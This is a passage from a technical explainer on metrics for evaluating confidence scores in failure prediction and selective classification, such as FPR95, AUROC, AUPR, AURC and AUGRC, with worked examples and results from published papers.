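| CIFAR-100, classifier accuracy | 77.0% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100, rate at 95% | 62.8% (FPR95) | 40.5% (FRR at 95% TRR) |

Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since the AUROCs differ by less than one percentage point and the rates at 95% by more than 20. The two teams also used separately trained networks, which could account for part of the gap. FPR95 is the larger value here, unlike for score A. This is probably because the MSP of correct predictions clusters near 1 but has a long tail of low values, so keeping 95% of them requires a low threshold.

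Granese and colleagues' own score is based on the sum of the squared probabilities of all classes, not only the largest probability. For a sentiment classifier for Amazon fashion reviews, it lowered the FRR at 95% TRR from 50.1% to 27.1%. To catch 95% of the errors, a user would therefore have to reject about a quarter of the correct predictions instead of half. The AUROC rose only from 87.4% to 89.7%.

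### TNR95 and other names

The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative cases that the system classifies as negative, or 1 − FPR. TNR95 is this rate at a TPR of 95%, so it equals 100% minus FPR95, and higher is better. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports both, for example an FPR95 of 62.76% and a TNR95 of 37.24%. TNR95 adds no information to FPR95, and its meaning also depends on which predictions count as positive. It is the share of errors caught if correct predictions are positive, and the share of correct predictions kept if errors are positive.

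Rejection and acceptance rates are easier to interpret, as long as a paper doesn't translate them back into positives and negatives. In biometrics, the false-rejection rate is the share of legitimate users whom a system turns away, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of impostors whom it lets in. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) gives "false positive rate" and "Type 1 error" as other names for the false-rejection rate. Granese and colleagues likewise call the rejection of a correct prediction a Type I error. But when correct predictions count as positive, a false positive is an accepted error, which corresponds to letting in an impostor. The keystroke paper cites a European access-control standard that limits false rejections to 1% and false acceptances to 0.001%, so confusing the two rates would change the limit by a factor of 1,000.

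In the Python library TorchUncertainty, *FPR95* requires the user to specify the positive label, such as 1 for out-of-distribution images. In probly, another Python library, *out_of_distribution_detection_fpr_at_x_tpr* always treats out-of-distribution images as positive and assumes that they have the higher scores. According to the documentation, the input can also be softmax confidence, but this tends to be lower for out-of-distribution images, so a user would first have to reverse its sign. Otherwise, the result can be close to 100% even for a good score. The same mistake with score A, with errors as the positives, would give almost exactly 100%.

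### Catching errors in multi-step answers

*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* treats errors as positives because it aims to flag most wrong answers with few false alarms. Its measure is FPR95 with the classes reversed and the true-positive rate set at 90% instead of 95%.

The researchers wanted to know whether to assign one confidence score to a language model's whole response or a separate score to each step. They used two public datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take an average of 5.1 steps, and the model sends a formula to a calculator at each step. CoQA contains conversations about a text, with an average of 13.5 questions, many of which depend on earlier answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B for each task. On CoQA, it got 81.2% of individual answers right but only 16.1% of whole conversations. GPT-5 marked answers as correct or incorrect by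 comparing them with reference answers. The researchers checked 100 samples from each dataset and found its marking more than 96% accurate.

They compared seven ways to produce a confidence score:

- The model states its own confidence.
- An untrained copy of Llama-3.2-11B, meaning one without training for this task, judges the answer.
- GPT-4.1-mini judges the answer.
- A regression model, made by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-11B, outputs a score between 0 and 1.
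- A reward model, trained to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, scores the answer.
- Self-certainty measures how far the model's output probabilities are from uniform.
- A small neural network predicts correctness from the model's internal activations.

For step-by-step scoring, the paper's rule is to flag a whole response if any step's score exceeds the threshold. The paper defines these scores as probabilities of error, so the rule requires the maximum of the step scores, but the paper's formula takes the minimum. The minimum would be right if scores were higher for correct answers.

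Some methods can't flag 90% of the incorrect answers without flagging every answer. The researchers then assign a rate of 100% and report the highest recall that the method can reach, shown here in brackets:

| Method | GSM8K, whole response | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole response | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (77%) | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 100% (52%) | 100% (75%) | 100% (73%) | 81% |
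| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% (81%) | 100% (48%) | 88% | 47.6% |
| Regression model | 44.1% | 31.4% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| Reward model | 92.8% | not tested | 100% (57%) | 88.7% |
| Self-certainty | 81.2% | 94.5% | 95% | 37.4% |
| Activations | 100% (77%) | 64.7% | 64.3% | 16.9% |

Scoring by step was better for every method on CoQA, but the results on GSM8K were mixed. The regression model that scored by step had the highest AUROC on both datasets, 90.7% on GSM8K and 95.2% on CoQA. It also did best on a set of questions about patients' clinical notes, with an AUROC of 94.0% and a rate of 15.2%, but that dataset is private, so other researchers can't reproduce the result.

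Ties explain the values of 100%. When the model stated its confidence in a whole GSM8K response, the highest recall was 13%, so 87% of the incorrect responses must have shared the top score. Any threshold that flags those also flags everything else. The actual false-positive rate is therefore 100% at the only threshold that reaches 95% recall, but this value doesn't reflect large differences between methods. GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 88.0% on whole GSM8K responses but still had a false-positive rate of 100%, because its recall stopped at 81%. Self-certainty by step had a slightly better rate of 94.5%, although its AUROC of 39.5% was worse than guessing.

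The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as an error. In 60 of 879 GSM8K test cases, the model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The regression model flagged 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 36.7% when it scored the whole response. Counting only wrong final answers as errors raised its step-level false-positive rate from 31.4% to 36.9%.

These results give only a loose lower bound on FPR95. On CoQA, the regression model by step accepts 83.1% of correct answers and about 10% of incorrect ones. Accepting 95% of the correct answers would require a looser threshold, so FPR95 must be at least about 10% and could be much higher.

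### What a paper has to state

A reader can interpret a reported false-positive rate only if the paper states which predictions are positive, whether a higher score means a prediction is more likely to be correct, and what TPR the threshold has to reach. If tied scores can prevent the threshold from reaching that TPR, the paper should also state the highest TPR it can reach and the false-positive rate assigned in that case. The safest wording avoids "positive", as in "the system accepts 38.6% of wrong predictions when it keeps 95% of correct ones".

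## Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves

FPR95 is measured at a single point on the ROC curve. Most papers on failure prediction also report at least one area under a curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. The usual ones are the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and two areas under precision-recall curves, AUPR-Success and AUPR-Error.

### AUROC compares pairs of predictions

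AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in which the correct one scores higher. A tie counts as half a pair, as in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), which evaluates confidence scores for a chest X-ray classifier.

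The example with 20 correct and 5 wrong predictions gives 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Of the 20 correct predictions, 10 score higher than the error at 0.89. For the errors at 0.74, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.35, the numbers of higher-scoring correct predictions are 16, 18, 19 and 20. The total is 83, so the AUROC is 83/100, or 0.83.

Each of the five errors adds a strip to the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The strip is 20 percentage points wide, and its height is the share of correct predictions that score higher than that error. The heights are 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%, so the AUROC is their average, 83%. AUROC is therefore the average TPR over all FPRs, which equals one minus the average FPR over all TPRs. For these predictions the average FPR is 17%, while the FPR at a TPR of 95% is 60%.

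A random score has an AUROC of about 50%, whatever the classifier's accuracy, and a perfect score has 100%. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel rate 80% to 90% as good and anything higher as excellent, though they call this scale debatable. The MSP of Zhu and colleagues' DenseNet on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 93.1%, which is excellent on that scale, even though its FPR95 is 38.6%.

### AUPR-Success and AUPR-Error

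A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. For AUPR-Success, correct predictions are the positive class, so recall is the TPR. For AUPR-Error, wrong predictions are the positive class, and the system flags the lowest-scoring predictions first. Precision is then the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that have been flagged.

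A common way to calculate the area is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive case. For AUPR-Error on the 25 predictions, the calculation is:

| Score of the error | Predictions flagged so far | Errors among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.62 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.89 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The mean is 0.62. The same calculation from the other end of the list gives an AUPR-Success of 0.95.

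These values mean little without their chance levels. If a score is unrelated to correctness, the predictions it flags contain about the same share of errors as the whole test set, at every recall. The chance level of AUPR-Error is therefore about the classifier's error rate, here 5/25 or 0.20, and that of AUPR-Success is about its accuracy, here 0.80. This is only approximate for small test sets. Over all possible orderings of these 25 predictions, average precision for the errors has a mean of 0.29, because an error that lands near the front of the list by luck gives a very high precision.

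AUPR-Error changes with the error rate, even if the quality of the score stays the same. If the test set contained every correct prediction twice, giving 40 correct predictions and the same 5 errors, AUROC would still be 0.83 and FPR95 would still be 60%. But AUPR-Error would fall from 0.62 to 0.49, because twice as many correct predictions would be ranked between one error and the next. Its chance level would fall from 0.20 to 0.11.

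Hendrycks and Gimpel reported all three areas for the MSP of three image classifiers, with the chance level for each:

| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | AUROC (chance) | AUPR-Success (chance) | AUPR-Error (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% (50%) | 100% (98%) | 48% (1.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% (50%) | 100% (95%) | 43% (5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% (50%) | 96% (79%) | 62% (21%) |

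On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Success rounds to 100%, but a random score would get 95%. This narrow range makes it hard to tell good scores apart. *TCPα* (2026), a paper on confidence estimation for music analysis, includes AUPR-Success "only for completeness".

The AUPR-Error of 43% on CIFAR-10 is more than eight times the chance level, but it is far below the AUROC of 93% because correct predictions greatly outnumber errors. The classifier made about 9,504 correct predictions and 496 errors. An AUROC of 93% means that, on average, 7% of the correct predictions, or about 665, score lower than an error. This is more than the total number of errors, so an operator who checks the least confident predictions will also check many correct ones. CIFAR-100 has the highest AUPR-Error of the three datasets despite having the lowest AUROC, mainly because its classifier makes many more errors.

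### Does AUPR suit rare errors better?

Hendrycks and Gimpel added AUPR because they considered AUROC "not ideal" when one class is much larger than the other. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues against this common view. The paper uses theory, simulations, real datasets and a literature review of over 1.5 million papers to argue that the view has led to many improper uses of AUPR, including in healthcare.

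AUROC gives every false positive the same weight. AUPR gives a false positive more weight when the threshold flags a smaller share of all cases, so false positives among the first cases flagged lower it most. In the 25 predictions, swapping the two lowest scores, so that the correct prediction has 0.35 and the error has 0.41, lowers AUROC by 0.01 and AUPR-Error by 0.10. Swapping the scores of the error at 0.89 and the correct prediction at 0.90 also lowers AUROC by 0.01, but lowers AUPR-Error by only 0.004.

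The rarity of errors is therefore not enough to justify using AUPR-Error. The measure depends mostly on the order of the least confident predictions, so it is sensible when an operator will check only those. If the main danger is a confident error, such as the one at 0.89, AUPR-Error is a poor choice because moving that error up the list hardly changes the score.

### When the measures disagree

In their 2019 paper, Corbière and colleagues used FPR95 and all three areas to compare four confidence scores:

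- MSP.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen units switched off, averages the softmax outputs and uses their entropy as the measure of uncertainty.
- Trust Score, which divides the distance from the image to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class.
- ConfidNet, their own second network, which estimates the probability of the true class.

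They tested the scores on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the classifier labels every pixel. All four scores used the same trained classifier for each test, so differences between them came from the scores and not from a better classifier. Monte Carlo dropout is a partial exception, because its random runs can change the predictions themselves. The results for three of the datasets, in percent, were:

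| Dataset | Score | FPR95 | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MSP | 31.28 | 48.18 | 99.54 | 93.20 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 36.60 | 43.87 | 99.52 | 92.85 |
| | Trust Score | 34.74 | 43.32 | 99.48 | 92.16 |
| | ConfidNet | 28.58 | 50.72 | 99.55 | 93.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 47.50 | 45.36 | 99.19 | 91.53 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 49.02 | 46.40 | 99.27 | 92.08 |
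| | Trust Score | 55.70 | 38.10 | 98.76 | 88.47 |
| | ConfidNet | 44.94 | 49.94 | 99.24 | 92.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 67.86 | 71.99 | 92.49 | 85.67 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 64.68 | 72.59 | 92.96 | 86.09 |
| | Trust Score | 71.74 | 66.82 | 91.58 | 84.17 |
| | ConfidNet | 62.96 | 73.68 | 92.68 | 86.28 |

ConfidNet had better FPR95, AUPR-Error and AUROC than the baselines in every setting, but Monte Carlo dropout had a higher AUPR-Success on both CIFAR datasets. Corbière and colleagues, who focused on AUPR-Error, write that ConfidNet beat the baselines in every setting.

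The ranking of MSP and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 also depends on the measure. Monte Carlo dropout has a better AUROC (92.08% against 91.53%) and AUPR-Error (46.40% against 45.36%), but a worse FPR95 (49.02% against 47.50%).

These differences are small, and this one did not reappear when Corbière and colleagues repeated the experiment over five training runs in their 2020 paper. On CIFAR-10, MSP was now slightly better on average by all three of the measures they kept (FPR95, AUROC and AUPR-Error), but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The 2019 results show that the measures can disagree, but they are weak evidence that the two scores really differ in this way.

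The smallest MNIST network provides a firmer example. Over the five runs, Trust Score had a mean AUPR-Error of 52.1%, compared with 47.3% for MSP, and the standard deviations were below 2 points. But the two were almost level on FPR95 (14.8% and 14.9%) and AUROC (97.4% and 97.3%).

### Crossing ROC curves

If one ROC curve is never below another, its AUROC is at least as high and its FPR95 is at least as low. So if one score has a higher AUROC but another has a lower FPR95, their curves must cross, as those of MSP and Monte Carlo dropout did on CIFAR-10 in 2019.

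To see how this happens, suppose a second score ranks the same 25 predictions differently. From highest to lowest, it puts 17 correct predictions first, then three errors, one correct prediction, two errors and finally two correct predictions. The two scores compare as follows:

| | Original score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| AUPR-Error | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| FPR at 80% TPR | 20% | 0% |
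| FPR at 90% TPR | 40% | 60% |
| FPR95 | 60% | 100% |

The second score ranks 17 of the 20 correct predictions above every error, but it ranks two correct predictions below everything else. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions must accept one of those two, and therefore all five errors as well. This barely lowers AUROC, because those two predictions are only a tenth of the correct ones. AUPR-Error falls because the two lowest-ranked predictions, which an operator checks first, are both correct.

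Scores with identical AUROCs can differ greatly on the other measures. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated three detectors of OOD images, each with an AUROC of 84.68%. They counted OOD images as positive, so FPR95 was the share of familiar images that a detector flagged when it caught 95% of the OOD ones. One detector had an FPR95 of 46.3% and another had 62.6%. The detector with the worse FPR95 had the larger area under the precision-recall curve with OOD images as positives, 85.7% compared with 63.9%.

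### An area or a fixed point?

The main argument for using the area under a curve is that a researcher often doesn't know which threshold an operator will choose, because the harm of each kind of mistake varies between uses. Performance at a single point on the curve can also overstate how good a score is overall, if the score happens to do well there.

The argument against using an area is that it includes thresholds nobody would use. For the original score, thresholds with an FPR above 60%, which accept more than three of the five errors, contribute 0.39 to the total AUROC of 0.83, or almost half.

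As a compromise, a partial area averages the TPR over a limited range of FPRs, such as 0% to 40%. This average is 65% for the original score and 85% for the second, a gap of 20 points, compared with 4 points for the full AUROC. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this range for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In that paper, failed attempts are the positive class, and a true positive is an alarm that comes before the robot fails. Such averages aren't directly comparable with an ordinary AUROC, because a random score, whose TPR equals its FPR, averages 20% over this range and 50% over the full range.

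Partial areas from different parts of the curve are also hard to compare fairly, because the average TPR always rises with the FPR. *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy* gives an example with an AUROC of 82%, in which the average TPR is 67% in the lowest third of the FPR range, 84% in the middle third and 94% in the highest. The average specificity falls from 93% to 67% to 40%. The paper therefore uses a normalised area that takes both into account, which is 85%, 81% and 76% for the three parts. By this measure, the classifier does best at low FPRs, which the overall AUROC doesn't show.

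Another option is to report the TPR at one very low FPR. Suppose one detector identifies one in every 1,000 positive cases with certainty and scores all other cases at random, while a second is very slightly better than chance on every case. Both can have an AUROC of 50.05%, but at an FPR of 0.001%, the first catches about 0.1% of the positive cases, roughly 100 times as many as the second.

For this reason, researchers who study attacks on private data report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 0.001%, and plot ROC curves on logarithmic axes to make low FPRs visible. The same argument applies to detectors of misalignment, which look for signs that a language model is, for example, deceiving its users. Rare cases matter a great deal in this work, and several such detectors had AUROCs between 97% and 99%, which made them hard to compare by AUROC.

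Failure prediction can adopt this practice only if the test set is large enough. When correct predictions are the positive class and the classifier makes 500 errors, accepting a single error gives an FPR of 0.2%, so keeping the FPR within 0.1% requires accepting none. When errors are the positive class, false positives are correct predictions flagged as errors, and with 9,500 correct predictions an FPR limit of 0.1% allows nine false alarms.

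*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) bases its choice of metric on whether the operator knows the threshold and whether there is a fixed budget of cases to flag. For a fixed budget, it recommends AUROC and AUPR if the threshold is uncertain, and precision and recall among the K flagged cases if the threshold is known. For example, a team that can check only the three least confident of the 25 predictions would find two errors under the original score, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 40%, and one error under the second score.

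When there is no fixed budget and the operator can decide each case independently, the paper recommends neither area. If the threshold is uncertain, it recommends the Brier score or log loss, which evaluate the predicted probabilities themselves and so depend on calibration. If the threshold is known, it recommends net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives by their consequences. It does not recommend FPR95 for any of these situations.

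Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting an area under a curve together with a measure at a fixed threshold. They say researchers should choose the threshold without using the OOD images in the final test, and use the same threshold for every dataset. Standard FPR95 doesn't meet this condition in failure prediction, because researchers set its threshold from the correct predictions in the test set.

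They also object that AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 ignore the distance between the scores of the two groups. If the groups are far apart, an operator can misjudge the threshold slightly without much harm. Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), averages the areas under two curves that plot the false-positive and false-negative rates against the threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, this equals (1 − d)/2, where d is the difference between the two groups' mean scores. The correct predictions in the example have a mean of 0.8385 and the wrong ones 0.62, so AUTC is 0.39, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike the other measures, AUTC changes if a researcher rescales the scores without changing their order.

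### Measures in papers from 2025 and 2026

Twelve papers from late 2025 and 2026 give an idea of current practice, though they are not a random sample. All twelve report AUROC or a version of it, such as the partial area under the curve used for robots.

Four of the papers report FPR95. *TCPα* and *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) use it with AUROC and both AUPRs, the same four measures that Corbière and colleagues used in 2019. *FailSAE* (2026), which predicts the errors of models that classify images without task-specific training, reports it with AUROC and accuracy. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) adds AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and makes clear that the false positives are wrong predictions mistaken for correct ones. A fifth paper, *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, fixes the TPR at 90% and counts errors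 as positive.

The choice of measure affects how large an improvement looks. On the main dataset in *TCPα*, the best score that needed no training had an AUROC of 86.3% and an AUPR-Error of 56.9%. The paper's own method reached 99.5% and 96.0%, a gain of 13 points in AUROC and 39 in AUPR-Error.

AURC or its variant E-AURC appears in five of the twelve papers. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and the study of chest X-rays use AURC with AUROC, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses E-AURC with AUROC. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) uses AURC for failure prediction and AUROC only for OOD detection. These measures can rank scores differently from AUROC. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* reports an AUROC of 84.2% for a nearest-neighbour score and 83.7% for MSP, but MSP has the better E-AURC.

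Research on language models often leaves out FPR95. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, uses AUROC and a measure of how many errors a system avoids by rejecting the worst-ranked 20% of predictions. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) uses AUROC and two measures that reflect calibration to compare methods across eleven language models and five text-classification datasets. Scores calculated from the probabilities of the label's words had mean AUROCs of 74% to 77%, while stated confidence and repeated sampling had 57% to 66%. Asking a model to choose from five levels, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", gave the best calibration of any method but a significantly worse AUROC.

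## How many errors remain among accepted predictions

A person who acts on an accepted prediction wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Selective risk measures this as the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, which is one minus precision. To calculate it from FPR95, a user also needs the classifier's accuracy.

### From FPR95 to selective risk

Write a for the accuracy and f for FPR95, both as fractions. At the threshold behind FPR95, the system accepts 95% of the correct predictions, which make up 0.95a of all predictions. It also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, which make up f(1 − a) of all predictions. Coverage, the share of all predictions that the system accepts, is the sum of these:

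- coverage = 0.95a + f(1 − a)
- selective risk = f(1 − a) / coverage

In the 2019 experiments of Corbière and colleagues, MSP had an FPR95 of 47.5% on CIFAR-10. That value would mean very different things for classifiers of different accuracy:

| Accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of rejected predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.5% | 11.1% | 28% |
| 92% | 91.2% | 4.2% | 52% |
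| 99% | 94.5% | 0.5% | 90% |

The ratio of wrong to correct predictions among those accepted is FPR95/0.95 times the ratio among all predictions. With an FPR95 of 47.5%, this factor is one half. A classifier with 92% accuracy makes 8 errors for every 92 correct predictions, and at that FPR95 its accepted predictions contain 4 errors for every 92 correct ones.

The last column is calculated from the rejected predictions. Correct rejected predictions make up 0.05a of all predictions, and wrong ones make up (1 − f)(1 − a). At 99% accuracy, a person reviewing the rejected predictions will find that nine out of ten were correct.

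Published results show the same effect. Zhu and colleagues' DenseNets had an FPR95 of 38.6% at 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 62.8% at 77.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The corresponding selective risks are 2.2% and 16.5%. FPR95 is only 1.6 times as high on CIFAR-100, but selective risk is 7.6 times as high, mostly because the CIFAR-100 classifier makes more than four times as many errors.

The formula also gives the FPR95 needed for a target selective risk. At 92% accuracy, a user who wants a selective risk of 1% while keeping 95% of the correct predictions needs an FPR95 of about 11%. If the FPR95 is higher, the user has to choose a stricter threshold and give up more correct predictions, but FPR95 doesn't measure how many.

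### Error rates in use

The relevant accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it will receive in use. If it is right 92% of the time on the test set but 80% of the time in use, its selective risk rises from 4.2% to 11.1%, even if TPR and FPR stay the same. Those rates may also change, because a classifier can make errors with higher confidence in unfamiliar conditions than on the test set.

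Some inputs may have no correct label. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 inputs belong to no known class and the threshold accepts half of them. On the other 950, the classifier has an accuracy of 92% and an FPR95 of 47.5%. The system then accepts about 830 correct predictions, 36 errors on known classes and 25 predictions on unknown inputs, so 6.9% of the accepted predictions are wrong, compared with 4.2% without the unknown inputs.

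### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage, as the threshold falls. These are some of its points for the 25 predictions used earlier:

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 44% | 1 | 9.1% |
| 17 | 68% | 1 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 80% | 2 | 10.0% |
| 22 | 88% | 3 | 13.6% |
| 25 | 100% | 5 | 20.0% |

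The FPR95 threshold accepts 22 predictions. Selective risk doesn't always rise with coverage. It falls from 9.1% to 5.9% between 11 and 17 accepted predictions, because the six added predictions are all correct and there is still only one error.

In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018), a CIFAR-100 classifier was wrong on about 29% of 10,000 images. When it answered only for the half with the highest MSP, it was wrong on about 6% of that half.

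A perfect confidence score would accept every correct prediction before any error. Its selective risk would be zero until coverage reached the classifier's accuracy a, and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. No confidence score can do better, because it can only reorder the predictions. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this limit to check whether a target is feasible before they compare scores. They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients with very rare diseases, and the best model's first suggestion was right in at most 4.6% of cases. Even with perfect confidence scores, a system that answered for 10% of the patients could be right for at most 46% of that group. Reaching 50% accuracy within the group would require a better classifier or lower coverage.

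### AURC and E-AURC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. For the 25 predictions, averaging the selective risks after accepting 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 25 predictions gives an AURC of 0.066.

Even a perfect score has an AURC above zero, because AURC includes coverages at which some errors must be accepted. With the 20 correct predictions ranked ahead of the 5 errors, the best possible AURC is (1/21 + 2/22 + 3/23 + 4/24 + 5/25) / 25, or 0.025. Geifman and colleagues subtract this from AURC to get the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is 0.040 here when calculated from unrounded values. For large test sets with error rate r, they approximate the best possible AURC by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). With only 25 predictions, this approximation gives 0.021, which is noticeably too low.

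AURC can favour a score with a poor FPR95. The second score from the discussion of crossing ROC curves has an FPR95 of 100% because it ranks two correct predictions last. But the 17 predictions it ranks highest are all correct, so its AURC is 0.050, better than the original score's 0.066. An operator who can accept only two thirds of the predictions should prefer the second score.

Subtracting the best possible AURC doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. If the classifier's error rate is r, a random confidence score has a selective risk of about r at every coverage, so its E-AURC is about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). That is 0.077 at 92% accuracy and 0.010 at 99%, although the score is equally useless in both cases.

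### The criticism of AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, accept selective risk as a measure for a system with a fixed threshold. But they object to averaging it over all thresholds, because the average gives too much weight to high-confidence errors.

When N predictions are ranked from most to least confident, an error in position t adds 1/k to the selective risk at every level k from t to N. Its contribution to AURC is therefore (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) / N. Among 25 predictions, an error in first place contributes 0.153, about 95 times as much as an error in last place, which contributes 0.0016. If the error at 0.89 had scored 0.995, AURC would rise from 0.066 to 0.183, while FPR95 would still be 60%.

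Two more invented scores for the same 25 predictions illustrate this. Score C ranks one error first, then all 20 correct predictions, then the other four errors. Score D ranks 15 correct predictions first, then all five errors, then the other five correct predictions.

| | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| FPR95 | 20% | 100% |
| Selective risk at 60% coverage | 6.7% | 0% |
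| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 5% | 25% |
| AURC | 0.169 | 0.076 |

Score D has a much better AURC than score C, although score C has the better AUROC and FPR95. Score C does worse on AURC because its selective risks are 100%, 50% and 33% after one, two and three accepted predictions. Few operators would run a classifier at such low coverage.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout with a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the network to abstain. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better AUROC, yet Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC, largely because of a few confident errors out of 446 in total. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may also amplify mistakes in the test labels.

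The effect can be large even in a big test set. If a classifier makes 446 errors on 10,000 images, the best possible AURC is about 0.0010, and one mislabelled image ranked first would nearly double it.

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, had already objected that AURC includes coverages of no practical interest. They count only the excess area at coverages above the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet, the image classifiers ViT and Swin had E-AURCs of 0.025 and 0.041, but over the restricted range both areas were about 0.0065. Most of ViT's advantage was therefore at coverages below about 84%. Ao and colleagues also propose a simpler measure, the accuracy among accepted predictions when coverage equals the classifier's accuracy. For the 25 predictions, 18 of the 20 most confident are correct, so this measure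 is 90%.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average generalized risk over all coverage levels, so lower values are better. Score C has an AUGRC of 0.056 and score D 0.064, so score C is better by this measure, as it is by AUROC.

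AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC, which follows from counting. An error is among the accepted predictions at its own level and at the level of every prediction ranked below it. Adding up the accepted errors over all levels therefore counts:

- each error once, for its own level;
- each pair of errors once, because one of them ranks below the other;
- each pair in which an error ranks above a correct prediction.

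For the 25 predictions, these counts are 5, 10 and 17, which add up to 32. Dividing 32 by the number of levels (25) and by the number of predictions (25) gives 32/625, or about 0.051.

In general, a test set of N predictions has (1 − a)N errors and aN correct predictions. The share of mixed pairs in which the error ranks higher is 1 − AUROC, so there are (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a)N² such pairs. There are about (1 − a)²N²/2 pairs of errors. Dividing by N² gives the formula for large samples:

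AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For the 25 predictions, the formula gives 0.047. The exact value is higher by (1 − a)/(2N), or 0.004, and this difference shrinks toward zero as N grows.

A perfect score leaves only the second term, and a random score has an AUGRC of (1 − a)/2. Traub and colleagues interpret AUGRC as the probability, for two random predictions, that both are wrong or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence. Their formula gives half of that probability. For example, a classifier that is always wrong has an AUGRC of 0.5, but the probability that both predictions are wrong is 1.

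The formula also shows the limits of AUGRC. For a fixed classifier, a is constant, so AUGRC ranks confidence scores in the same order as AUROC. The two rankings can differ only when the classifiers differ in accuracy. AUGRC also gives little weight to low coverages, where the system accepts few predictions and therefore few errors.

### How far the rankings changed

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by AURC and by AUGRC. When they averaged each score's rank over 500 random resamples of the test set, the top three differed between the two measures on five datasets. On the original test sets, the top three differed on only three datasets, and the same score ranked first under both measures on all six.

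Some scores changed rank by several places. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC. On BREEDS, a set of photographs grouped into broad categories, the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout fell from fourth to ninth. But the six scores in fourth to ninth place on BREEDS had AUGRCs between 0.00686 and 0.00698, so a large change in rank there reflected a very small difference in performance. The choice of measure therefore matters in close comparisons, but these results don't show that researchers who used AURC picked the wrong score as the best.

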